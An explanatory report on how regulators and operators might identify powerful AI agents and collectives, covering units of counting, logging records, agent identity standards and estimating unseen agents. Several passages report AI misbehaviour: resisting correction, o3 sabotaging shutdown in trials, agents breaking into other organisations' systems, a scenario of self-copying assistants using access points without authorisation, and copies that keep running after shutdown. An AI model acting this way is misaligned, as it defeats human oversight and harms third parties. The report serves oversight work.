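# How to identify powerful AI agents and groups of agents in a shared environment

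## What makes an AI agent or a group of agents powerful

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a program that runs code. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans, the software around it carries out an action, and the model observes the result before planning again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop, so the paper does not count it as an agent.

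AI agents increasingly share marketplaces, code repositories and company networks with other agents. Some may gain far more money, computing power, access or influence than the rest. Regulators, auditors and platform operators might reasonably want to identify these agents, and to do so they first have to define "powerful".

### Agents and the links between them

Suppose a baker sends an agent to a wholesale website to buy flour. The baker is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. To save time, the agent runs as three *instances*, or running copies of the same model, and each asks a different mill for a quote. The company that runs the website is the *operator*. The website is a *shared environment* because agents with different principals can affect one another there.

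Suppose the agents of four bakeries find that mills give a discount on full lorry loads of flour, and start ordering together. They have become a *collective*, a set of agents whose actions are coordinated enough that it makes sense to assess them as one. A collective can form without anyone setting it up, and the bakers may not even know that theirs exists.

The operator can draw all this as an *interaction graph*, a map with agents as points and their messages, payments or task assignments as links. Four points with heavy traffic among themselves and a joint payment to one mill would stand out. Other links are less obvious. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write. Two selling agents that adjust their prices in response to each other's posted prices are linked even if they never exchange messages, and that link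 wouldn't appear on a map of messages. Even a complete graph doesn't show how much money each agent has or what it could do with it.

### The proposal from Google DeepMind

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, sets the task of finding powerful agents. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one very capable system, which its developer can test before release. The paper suggests that AGI may instead first appear as a group of agents, none of them general on its own, that pass each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. There would then be no single system to test, and the group might grow powerful before anyone noticed.

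Their remedies include measures to stop any single agent, orchestrator (an agent that hands out tasks to others), entity that holds agents, or collective from amassing outsized power and compute. They fear that such a group could outcompete the rest of the market, then use its gains to resist correction. To find powerful agents and collectives, they suggest building on methods for identifying power in social networks, citing Fombrun (1983). They would also account for each agent's affordances (the actions open to it), resources and tools, because those methods treat power as influence.

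The paper says little more on the subject, which it covers in one paragraph without a formula or worked example. Elsewhere it lists signs that could trigger automatic restrictions, such as one agent monopolising computing resources, an agent creating new agents at a high rate, or a sudden jump in success on test tasks, but it gives no numbers for these.

One proposal is to inspect entities more closely if they engage in excessive power-seeking. But an agent can gain a great deal of power without seeking any, because everyone else relies on it, and checking only for power-seeking behaviour would miss such an agent.

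### Four meanings of power

Tomašev and colleagues mention influence, affordances, resources and ownership within a few lines. An investigator has to examine them separately because each requires different records.

*Holdings* are what an agent or group can use: compute, money, data, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and other agents it can set to work. Compute is especially important. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares it to food, which people need in order to do anything at all, but notes that, unlike extra food, extra compute lets an agent perform more operations, with larger swarms, more reasoning steps and more memory.

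*Influence* is how much one agent changes what other agents do. An agent can have a lot of influence even if it owns almost nothing.

*Ability* is the range of outcomes that an agent or collective can bring about, whether or not it tries. A group can have an ability that none of its members has. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work and writes up the result, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends.

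*Control* is the power to direct, fund, alter or stop an agent or collective. This power often belongs entirely to parties outside the agents. *How to Count AIs* points out that whoever controls an agent's resources gains leverage over its choices, so rented compute is both a resource for the agent and a means for the provider to control it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) adds that cloud providers, financial institutions and large software platforms are gatekeepers, since their access rules can enable or disable other people's agents.

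On the flour website, four different parties could easily hold these four kinds of power. A supermarket chain's buying agent has the largest budget, and so the largest holdings. It buys from whichever mill comes first in a quality ranking compiled by a small agent with no budget. When that small agent moves a mill from first place to fifth, most buyers change supplier. The four bakeries' agents have little money and nobody follows their lead, but one can sign contracts, another has a login to the mills' delivery schedule and a third can write code. Together they could divert a week's lorries, which the supermarket's agent cannot do. A software firm hosts all four bakery agents, writes their instructions and can switch them off. An inspector who ranked everyone by spending would identify only the supermarket's agent as powerful.

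Sharp and colleagues instead start from the people who use agents and ask whether they have one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number of agents falls under holdings, and their quality falls mostly under ability. Under their scheme, quality and quantity compound, so someone with many good agents is further ahead than either measure alone would suggest. Two users can also get quite different results from identical agents, so it is risky to infer ability from the model's name.

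### How an advantage can grow

Over time, one kind of power can turn into another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, describes a feedback loop in which people with money get better agents, those agents extract more money, and their advantage becomes entrenched. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which capable agents earn money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power makes them more capable. They treat this as the standard case of *substrate capture*, in which a few agents gain disproportionate and self-reinforcing influence over shared infrastructure. Reputation can also reinforce itself, because agents with good standing attract more dealings, which generate more ratings, whatever the quality of their work.

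The evidence is much better for some parts of this loop than for others. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better outcomes when they negotiated with other agents, which supports the step from capability to wealth. For the step from wealth back to capability, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a growing firm can afford more chips and data, which make its AI more capable, and calls such effects "self-evidently already occurring". This is plausible, but it is an assertion about firms, not a measurement of agents. Reid and colleagues themselves present the full loop as an extrapolation.

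The loop in which an agent reinvests its earnings in compute could also break. The agent's principal may take the profit, or more compute may add little to what the agent can do. Sharp and colleagues think that returns could diminish for many tasks while the cost of running models falls, so that cheap agents become good enough. Still, because such a loop is possible, an investigator should record an agent's holdings over time. A single reading cannot distinguish an agent that reinvests its earnings and doubles its compute every month from one whose holdings have not changed for a year.

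### Who is in a position to see

How much of this anyone can detect depends on who governs the environment. In a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own agents to sort and assess claims. The organisation sets every permission and can log every exchange and trace what each agent uses, so in principle it can draw the whole interaction graph. But the traces of a single task may be scattered across the working memory of many agents, with no complete record, so even here someone has to design the logging in advance.

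*Federated governance* means that several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The flour website is an example. Each organisation can inspect its own agents, but its logs don't cover anyone else's, so it cannot see the wider pattern in which its agents take part. The operator of the shared environment is best placed to see that pattern, provided the rules require members to share records. The operator also needs to know who owns each agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, as a condition of entry, every agent should carry an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and that any agent it helps to create should carry one too. An agent's abilities are still harder to establish than its traffic, because the operator cannot examine the internals of another company's agent.

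No one governs the whole of an *open environment*, such as the public internet. A platform operator could monitor the interaction graph, but Reid and colleagues state that this method does not work in open environments, because no platform mediates between participants. The alternatives they mention, such as pooling data among volunteers or drawing statistical inferences from a partial view, are at an early stage.

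The number of agent accounts in a shared environment can be a very poor guide to the number of independent parties behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues take this as some evidence of fabricated identities, but it does not prove deceit, because one person can openly run dozens of agents.

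An organisation can also be wrong about which setting it is in. If a shop builds a service agent for human customers and some customers start sending their own agents, the system now contains agents that the shop does not govern and may not have noticed.

### Reasons for looking, and an objection

Tomašev and colleagues are motivated by the safety argument that a group of agents with enough resources could resist correction, and that checks on individual agents might never reveal it. The urgency of this problem is debatable. Reid and colleagues report from their talks with companies that by mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents with one another, except in coding tools that hand sub-tasks to parallel workers. They have not seen agents capture shared infrastructure at scale. However, a group of agents has already caused harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke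 into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A competition authority could consider an agent powerful because of the advantage it gives a firm over rivals and consumers. Sharp and colleagues describe how a dominant firm can use its private data to build better agents, which attract more users and yield more data. They also cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently outnegotiated a weaker consumer agent.

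Accountability can also be hard to assign when harm emerges from many small steps by many agents, because there may be no decisive step to blame. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law already handles a similar problem by holding a firm liable as a single body, and they suggest similar structures for collectives of agents. A court could apply such a rule only after someone had established which agents belonged to the collective and who could have stopped it.

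One counterargument is that size is not harmful in itself. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), observe that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Sharp and colleagues add that capping agents' power could slow innovation, and that forcing firms to share compute could leave too little for large projects that benefit the public.

The reply is strongest against the competition argument, where a regulator ought to show harm before it intervenes. It is weaker against the safety argument, which aims to identify a group that could resist correction before the group has any occasion to do so. The reply also applies more to penalties and caps than to scrutiny. *Designation*, a formal decision that an agent, collective or controller is powerful enough to need extra scrutiny, does not require a finding of fault.

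### The order of the work

An investigator first decides what to count as one agent, because a hundred instances may be one agent or a hundred, and every later figure depends on that choice. The investigator then turns to the records and estimates how many agents and how much activity are missing from them. The investigator has to look for hidden groups before measuring power, because a fortune spread over twenty accounts looks like twenty modest sums.

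Measuring holdings, influence and ability is worthwhile only after that, with ability last because it may require tests as well as records. The investigator then establishes who controls each group and decides whom to designate. Some steps will usually have to be repeated. For example, if the search for a controller reveals that two groups draw on the same payment account, they may be one group, and the investigator has to recalculate the totals.

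## Deciding what counts as one agent or one group

Any claim about the largest or most influential agent depends on what the investigator counted as one agent. If the investigator listed the baker's buying agent as three separate instances, it would look a third of its real size.

### A marketplace of eight agents

In a hypothetical marketplace, eight agents, A to H, together use 1,000 GPU-hours of compute a week. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Some of the agents pass tasks to others.

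| Agent | GPU-hours a week | Account that pays | Source of its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | its own | all its own |
| B | 160 | its own | a quarter from H, the rest its own |
| C | 120 | shared with D and E | half from H, the rest its own |
| D | 120 | shared with C and E | half from H, the rest its own |
| E | 120 | shared with C and D | half from H, the rest its own |
| F | 100 | its own | half from B, the rest its own |
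| G | 80 | its own | half from F, the rest its own |
| H | 60 | its own | all its own |

Who holds the most compute depends on whether an inspector counts agents or payers. A holds the most of any agent, with 24% of the total, but it comes second among payers, behind the account that pays for C, D and E, which holds 360 hours, or 36%. Two inspectors could therefore read the records correctly and still give a regulator different names. A rule that applied to anyone above 30% would cover that account if the regulator counted payers, but nobody if it counted agents.

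### Six possible units

Agents and payers are only two of the options. An investigator could reasonably count any of the following.

| Unit | What the count shows | What it misses | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Skills and faults common to every copy | Whom each copy works for, and its money and tools | Could one fault affect many agents at once? |
| Instance | Which running copy took a particular step | What the copies achieve together | What happened in this incident? |
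| Account or key | What someone did with one set of credentials | Who holds the credentials, and how many other sets they have | What can the operator block today? |
| Persistent agent with memory | Conduct over weeks, through restarts | Short-lived helpers, and owners in common | Is this agent gaining influence? |
| Principal | Everything held on behalf of one person or firm | Alliances between principals, and agents that exceed their instructions | Who has the most, and who answers for it? |
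| Collective | What several agents can do together | Differences among the members | Can the group do what no member can? |

The model is the easiest of these to name, but it is usually the least useful for finding concentrated power because rival firms rent the same one. Even a model can be hard to classify. Amazon's Alexa, as *How to Count AIs* notes, currently runs on a custom build of Anthropic's Claude, so an inspector could list it under either company.

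It is harder to decide what counts as one agent when the agent is persistent. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a *harness* (the software that runs the model in a loop and turns its output into actions) and a *scaffold* (additional software that supplies tools and memory). Much of what persists is ordinary text. On the agent social network Moltbook, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, its posting rules and what carries over between sessions.

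Philosophers disagree about whether an agent survives when its owner keeps those files but swaps the model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, discusses Beckmann and Butlin's view that a change of model breaks a "virtual instance" even if the user's conversation carries on. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary. An investigator doesn't need to settle the question, because the choice depends on what they are assessing. They can treat it as the same agent when tracking holdings, since the money and passwords stay where they were, but it is better to count it as a new agent when judging ability, because test results for the old model may no longer apply.

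Shared memory is also weaker evidence than it seems that two instances are one agent. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that stored information can constrain an agent's next action only if the scaffold has made it available to the model at that moment. Two instances that share an archive may therefore act on different parts of it.

It seems sensible by default to treat instances as one agent if they share instructions, memory and credentials, and to record the principal separately. This keeps C, D and E distinct as agents but still lets an inspector add them up by payer.

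### Why a head count fails

Agents are harder to count than people, because each person has one body and keeps it. Agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, and each of these causes a different counting problem.

Copying an agent increases the number of agents but doesn't necessarily add power. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), copying the weights with the standing instructions, and copying the entire conversation so far. The last produces two agents with the same memories and the same half-finished task, and neither has a better claim to be the original. If they share the original's budget, twice as many agents now control the same resources.

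A large agent can go unnoticed when its work is split among several instances. If an agent that uses 300 GPU-hours a week divides its work equally among ten instances, a list of instances will show ten unremarkable entries of 30 hours each. Splitting work this way is easy. The makers of Kimi K2.5, a model released for agent work, advertise that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

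Agents rarely merge at a definite moment. The four bakery agents might move from placing joint orders to sharing a memory, and no log entry would mark when they became one collective. They may also run on models from different companies, so grouping agents by model wouldn't reveal the merger either.

Deletion can make a count of agents too low or too high. A snapshot on Friday evening misses an instance that ran for twenty minutes on Tuesday, while a register of every account ever opened fills up with agents that nobody runs any more.

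An agent may also be replaced gradually, receiving new weights one month, revised instructions the next and a fresh memory after that. *How to Count AIs* compares this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and concludes that psychological continuity doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by adding up use over a fixed period instead of counting instances. The weekly GPU-hours charged to one payer are the same whether the work ran on one instance or fifty, and whether or not those instances still exist. The payer can still evade this measure by opening more accounts. Such accounts are *Sybil identities*, which look independent but belong to one party, and finding them takes a separate investigation.

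### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law needs to identify AI agents in two senses. *Thin identity* ties each act of an AI to a human principal, much as banking rules require a bank to know who is behind an account. *Thick identity* distinguishes agents from one another by sorting instances and sub-agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

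They explain the need for thick identity with a pair of twins. Anna gets the blame whenever she or her sister Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are happy so long as either gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and sign over her assets to Betty to keep them from being seized. The authorities should treat the sisters as two agents in the first case and one in the second. An operator who caps each agent's compute faces the same problem, since a capped agent may not mind the cap if an uncapped copy can finish the job.

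The paper's opening story, set in 2030, is a good test of the distinction. A householder lets a Claude assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of the agents consult a service based on GPT-7, a group of small Qwen agents probes the router, and the family's Alexa coordinates with them all. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using nearby access points without authorisation, including one belonging to a defence contractor.

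The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the proposed routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that called itself Claude.

The FBI first needs thin identity, which the story doesn't provide. The agent's name includes a model and a build number, but any number of customers could share these, and the agent could have made the name up. It appears to have taken prompts from both Alexa and MeshBoost, so it may have worked for the household, for MeshBoost or for somebody else. The paper also offers a version in which the culprit is a stranger who used a jailbroken GPT-7 and fifteen Qwen agents to trap an innocent Claude. The surviving records might look much the same either way. An operator who wants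 thin identity therefore has to establish it before the agents act, for example with the owner-linked identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Even a complete list of owners would not settle whether the original assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Suppose the unclaimed Claude is one of them. Shutting down only that one would achieve little if all eighteen pursue the same goals, because the others would carry on. But if each has its own goals, shutting them all down would remove seventeen that did nothing wrong.

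Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, which would favour grouping the copies together. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a model can respond to a more dramatic prompt for many reasons and the trials did not test whether running copies work for one another.

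Investigators cannot yet measure thick identity reliably, because they have to infer goals from behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. To address this, it proposes a new kind of legal body, the algorithmic corporation, which would give AIs an incentive to sort themselves into coherent units.

Thin identity may be enough in some environments. *When Agents Talk* describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor", since its human creator determines its beliefs and topics. Adding up holdings by owner mostly requires thin identity. Thick identity matters more when agents with different principals pursue a common goal, or when an agent goes beyond what its principal asked for, because totals by owner would miss both.

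### What the Moltbook figures count

The figure of 88 agents per person on Moltbook is the site's 1.5 million registered agents divided by its 17,000 owner accounts, which may not match the number of people. It comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers found the site's database open to anyone.

Few owners may have had close to the average number of agents. Wiz found no limit on the rate of registration, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reported that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, claimed to have registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. A few days later, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, put the number at 1 million. Neither article makes clear whether these accounts were among the 1.5 million. If 500,000 of them were, everyone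 else had an average of about 59 agents, and if 1 million were, about 29. These averages also assume that every agent had an owner, but each agent's record included a separate token for claiming ownership, and Wiz doesn't report how many agents had been claimed.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of those registered, posted or commented between the launch in January and 6 October 2026. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten. The ratio of the 184,909 active agents to the 17,000 owners, about 11 to one, means very little because the owner count dates from the first days of the site and the activity count covers eight months.

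The 17,000 figure is a count of owner accounts, and one person could have several, so it is not a reliable count of people. Some of the "agents" may also have been people, because the site could not check whether a post came from an AI or from a human with a script. The ownership record could not establish who was using an agent. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains, anyone with a valid token could act on an agent's behalf, and the open database had exposed roughly 1.5 million tokens.

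The ratio also does not show how unevenly the agents behaved. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 32% of a set of 405,707 comments. The timing of these comments suggested a single operator, but their text was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or one who varied the text on purpose. In either case, a count of accounts would record them as four out of more than a million.

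To avoid this confusion, an operator can label each action as it happens with the instance, the credentials, the persistent agent, the payer and, if known, the principal. An inspector can then regroup the records by whichever unit suits the question. If the operator stores only an account name, nobody can recover the other labels after the instances have ended.

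## Collecting the records and estimating what they miss

An operator can label every action on its own site, but an agent there may rent hardware from one company, use a second company's model and pay through a third. Each company holds only part of the record. An auditor has to work out who holds which part, get access to it, and estimate how much is missing from the combined logs.

### Who can see what

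Six kinds of organisation may hold useful records. (Tokens, in the first row, are the chunks of text by which providers meter a model's work.)

| Record holder | What it can see | Blind spot | Route to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, tokens, requests to use tools | What happened after the request; copies of the model that others run | Logging laws, court order, voluntary cooperation |
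| Cloud provider | Hardware use and the paying customer | What the hardware was doing; a reseller's own customers | The customer's consent, court order |
| Platform operator | Messages and trades on its site | Private channels and other sites | Terms of entry |
| Payment firm | Amounts, payers and payees | Barter, unpaid favours, transfers inside one account | Financial regulators' powers, the account holder's consent |
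| Identity registry | Registered agents and their principals | Unregistered agents; what registered ones do | Public look-up, registry rules |
| Affected third party | Traffic that reached its systems, and any damage | Who sent the traffic, and why | Incident reports, notice clauses in contracts |

Model providers see more of an agent's planning than anyone else because every step of its loop passes through the model. But a tool call in their logs is only a request, which the customer's machines often carry out, so providers may never learn whether, for example, a payment went through.

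Providers can also know little about their users. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, normally doesn't see the prompts sent to other people's copies.

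Regulators have a limited legal claim to these logs. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. But, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out, agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, and the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Singapore asks developers for information and access to models but does not require either. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in October that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less (The Straits Times, *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*).

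Cloud records are good evidence of how much hardware a customer used, but they don't reliably show who used it. For example, the software firm that hosts all four bakery agents would appear as one customer. An operator without the power to demand these records can still require a monthly usage statement as a condition of entry, since customers can get one from their own provider.

Card payments used to look the same whether a person or an agent made them, but some payment schemes now mark those made by agents. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. An agent that types in its owner's card number would still look like the owner.

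Third parties often depend on others to tell them what happened. In September 2026 Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to its health statistics portal in June. The US practices for such incidents, which include notifying the government, are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A firm that wants guaranteed prompt notice has to write it into its contracts. Participants at a workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, called for stronger clauses of this kind.

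### The minimum record

An auditor can do most of the later work with six fields per action. Here is how the baker's agent might appear in the flour website's log.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 09:14:07 UTC | Nobody can put events from two firms' logs in order |
| Agent | Buying agent 31, instance 2 | One agent can look like several |
| Parent agent | Buying agent 31, instance 1 | Delegated work looks like the agent's own idea |
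| Principal | Hill Street Bakery | Nobody can add up holdings by owner |
| Action | Asked Mill 4 for a quote on two tonnes of flour | The log shows that the agent was there but not what it did |
| Resource used | 3,100 tokens, charged to account 77 | Nobody can total the compute or the money |

The parent is the agent that started the logged agent or gave it the task. If two different agents did this, the log should list both. In the marketplace of eight agents, a quarter of B's tasks come from H. Without the parent field, B would seem to have chosen all its tasks itself.

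It is easy to lose track of an agent's parent when a task passes between companies. One draft remedy is the transaction token, a piece of data that carries the original authorisation along the whole chain of requests. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the NIST blog post *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) discusses this token among other mechanisms.

The log should also be tamper-evident. A common method is to give each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later edits an entry, its code no longer fits the entries that follow. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start, so software that the agent can't control should write the log, and the auditor should compare it with the other party's log. Mill 4, for example, ought to have its own record of a request at 09:14.

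A complete log can still be hard to read. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages may drift from ordinary language towards compressed formats that people can't follow. They suggest requiring a readable explanation with each handover, though the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning. The action field is safer if it records the effect, such as an order or a payment, rather than the agent's description of it.

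An investigator needs an inventory as well as the action log. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the NIST workshop stressed keeping detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers.

### How agent identifiers work

The simplest identifier is a signature on a web request. The agent's owner creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public one. Web Bot Auth, which Reid and colleagues suggest firms adopt for their agents, works this way. A valid signature proves that the sender had the private key and that nobody altered the signed parts of the request on the way. But anyone who steals the key can also sign requests, and fifty instances can share one key.

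A domain name can connect the key to an owner. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* describes two draft standards that use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. With DNS-AID, an owner publishes details of its agents in its domain's records, where others can find them. The Agent Name Service ties each agent's identity to a domain and lets others verify it with certificates. GoDaddy runs a registry based on the Agent Name Service. According to its company statement, Zawya's *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents*, anyone can confirm which domain an agent belongs to, but only agents with extended verification have a confirmed organisation behind them. A person who buys twenty domains could therefore register twenty agents that look unrelated.

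A credential can also name the principal. An issuer, such as a bank or government office, checks the baker's identity and signs a statement that the holder of a particular key may act for her, for instance to spend up to £500 on flour before the end of the year. The agent presents the statement and signs a fresh message to show that it holds the key. The website then checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the company Proof has launched x401, a protocol that lets an online service ask who authorised an agent's actions.

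Even this credential doesn't prove that the baker wanted this particular purchase, that she legally controls the agent, or that she isn't a front for someone else. It also can't show how many other agents she has. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential, from which all their agents' credentials would derive, but they note that the identity checks this needs are hard to scale.

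Many users skip all of this and give the agent their own password. Fisher warns in a post, as recounted by @IT, that this makes it hard to establish who acted. Agents that run on a user's own computer with that user's permissions are also hard to track in a central register. Long-lived access keys may not prove identity well either, and anyone who steals one can use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

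Credentials also need an issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no such issuer for agents. They note that a free automated service called Let's Encrypt issues certificates for secure websites, but that nobody has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no one stays in contact with every website that might check it. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for an agent that runs for months.

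### Where the schemes stood in late 2026

By November 2026, governments had published standards and tested prototypes, but none of the main schemes in China, Singapore or the United States legally required every agent to carry an identifier.

China had gone furthest, publishing seven national standards on how agents connect that cover, among other things, identity codes, identity management, discovery of other agents and the use of tools. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing. That is a real start, but Moltbook alone had 1.5 million registered agents. The standards provide for issuing, suspending, restoring and withdrawing an agent's identity. The Russian-language report *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией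 и контролем доступа* (2026) makes clear that they are recommendations, not binding law.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, was still exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the domain name system could identify agents across platforms. In October the four companies demonstrated a design called Chain of Trust, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. On 4 November an MP, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it may do. The government replied that the work with industry would help it assess whether a registry was needed, as The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reported. A narrower registry was in development for public agencies to track their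 own agents and the officers responsible for them.

In the United States, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten NIST principles. They would give each agent its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them as a starting blueprint. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it has yet to release its demonstrations and practice guide.

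A standard can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but someone still has to decide who must comply and who checks. Until governments do, contracts are probably the most dependable way to require that evidence. The flour website, for example, needs no new law to demand a credential that names the principal.

### Estimating how many agents the logs miss

Suppose an auditor has a month of logs from a marketplace. The payment logs show 400 agents, the message logs show 300, and 120 appear in both. The auditor has therefore seen 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different agents.

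The overlap gives a clue to how many there are in total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Of the 300 agents in the message logs, 120 (40%) are also in the payment logs. If the payment logs catch 40% of all agents, then the 400 agents in them are 40% of the total:

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

On this estimate, the auditor has seen 58% of the agents and missed 420. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of agents is about 880 to 1,110.

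That margin assumes that an agent in one log is no more likely than any other agent to be in the second. This is often false, because the same habits keep an agent out of both. For example, an agent that runs once a month makes few payments and sends few messages. Suppose the marketplace really has 2,000 agents, 200 busy and 1,800 quiet.

| | Agents | In payment logs | In message logs | In both |
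|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 200 | 160 | 120 | 96 |
| Quiet | 1,800 | 240 | 180 | 24 |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 120 |

The logs contain the same totals as before, so the auditor would again estimate 1,000, half the true number. The busy agents appear in both logs so often that they inflate the overlap, which makes the logs look more complete than they are.

Agents with no chance of appearing in either log are a bigger problem, because the estimate leaves them out entirely. Some might run on their owners' machines, swap services without paying and talk over a private channel. The logs would be the same whether there were 50 such agents or 5,000. Reid and colleagues also describe a possible shadow population of copies that keep running after their owner believes it has shut them down. An auditor looking for hidden power would especially want to find such agents.

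Other errors push the estimate up. If the payment firm records account names while the platform records agent names, the auditor may fail to match 40 of the 120 shared agents. That would reduce the overlap to 80 and raise the estimate to 1,500. Turnover among agents also raises the estimate if the two logs cover different months. So the true number could be below 1,000, although with well-matched logs from the same period, an estimate of 1,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

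The auditor can improve the estimate by calculating it separately for each kind of agent. In the example, the busy agents give 160 × 120 / 96 = 200 and the quiet ones give 240 × 180 / 24 = 1,800, which add up to the true total. This works only if the auditor can tell the two kinds apart. The auditor can also release test agents and check which logs record them. If 7 out of 50 quiet test agents appear in the payment logs, those logs probably record around 14% of similar agents, but the test doesn't measure how many the logs miss among kinds of agent that nobody thought to imitate.

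The share of agents seen is also a poor guide to the share of activity seen. The 420 missing agents might account for 1% of the compute or most of it. Suppose the cloud provider's meter shows that the marketplace of eight agents used 1,250 GPU-hours in a week, but the marketplace's own records cover only 1,000. The missing 250 could belong to a ninth agent that is larger than A, which uses 240. They could also belong to A's payer, whose total would then be 490 hours, more than the 360 used by the account that C, D and E share. That account leads A's by 120 hours in the records, so the auditor can be sure of the lead only if fewer than 120 hours are missing.

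### Open environments and pooled reports

All of these estimates assume that someone can collect at least two logs. In an open environment there may be nobody to do this, since Reid and colleagues find that there is no place from which to observe the whole population and no operator to monitor it. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. The paper concludes that a significant part of the population has no verifiable identity.

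One response is for cloud providers, platforms and payment firms to pool their logs. They have good reason to hesitate, because the logs reveal customers' business and sometimes their private lives. The six-field record reduces this problem by leaving out the text of messages. The firm that holds the text can keep it until an investigator makes a specific, lawful request. Even so, a list of who dealt with whom can be sensitive. For example, an agent's regular payments to a clinic could reveal that its owner is a patient there.

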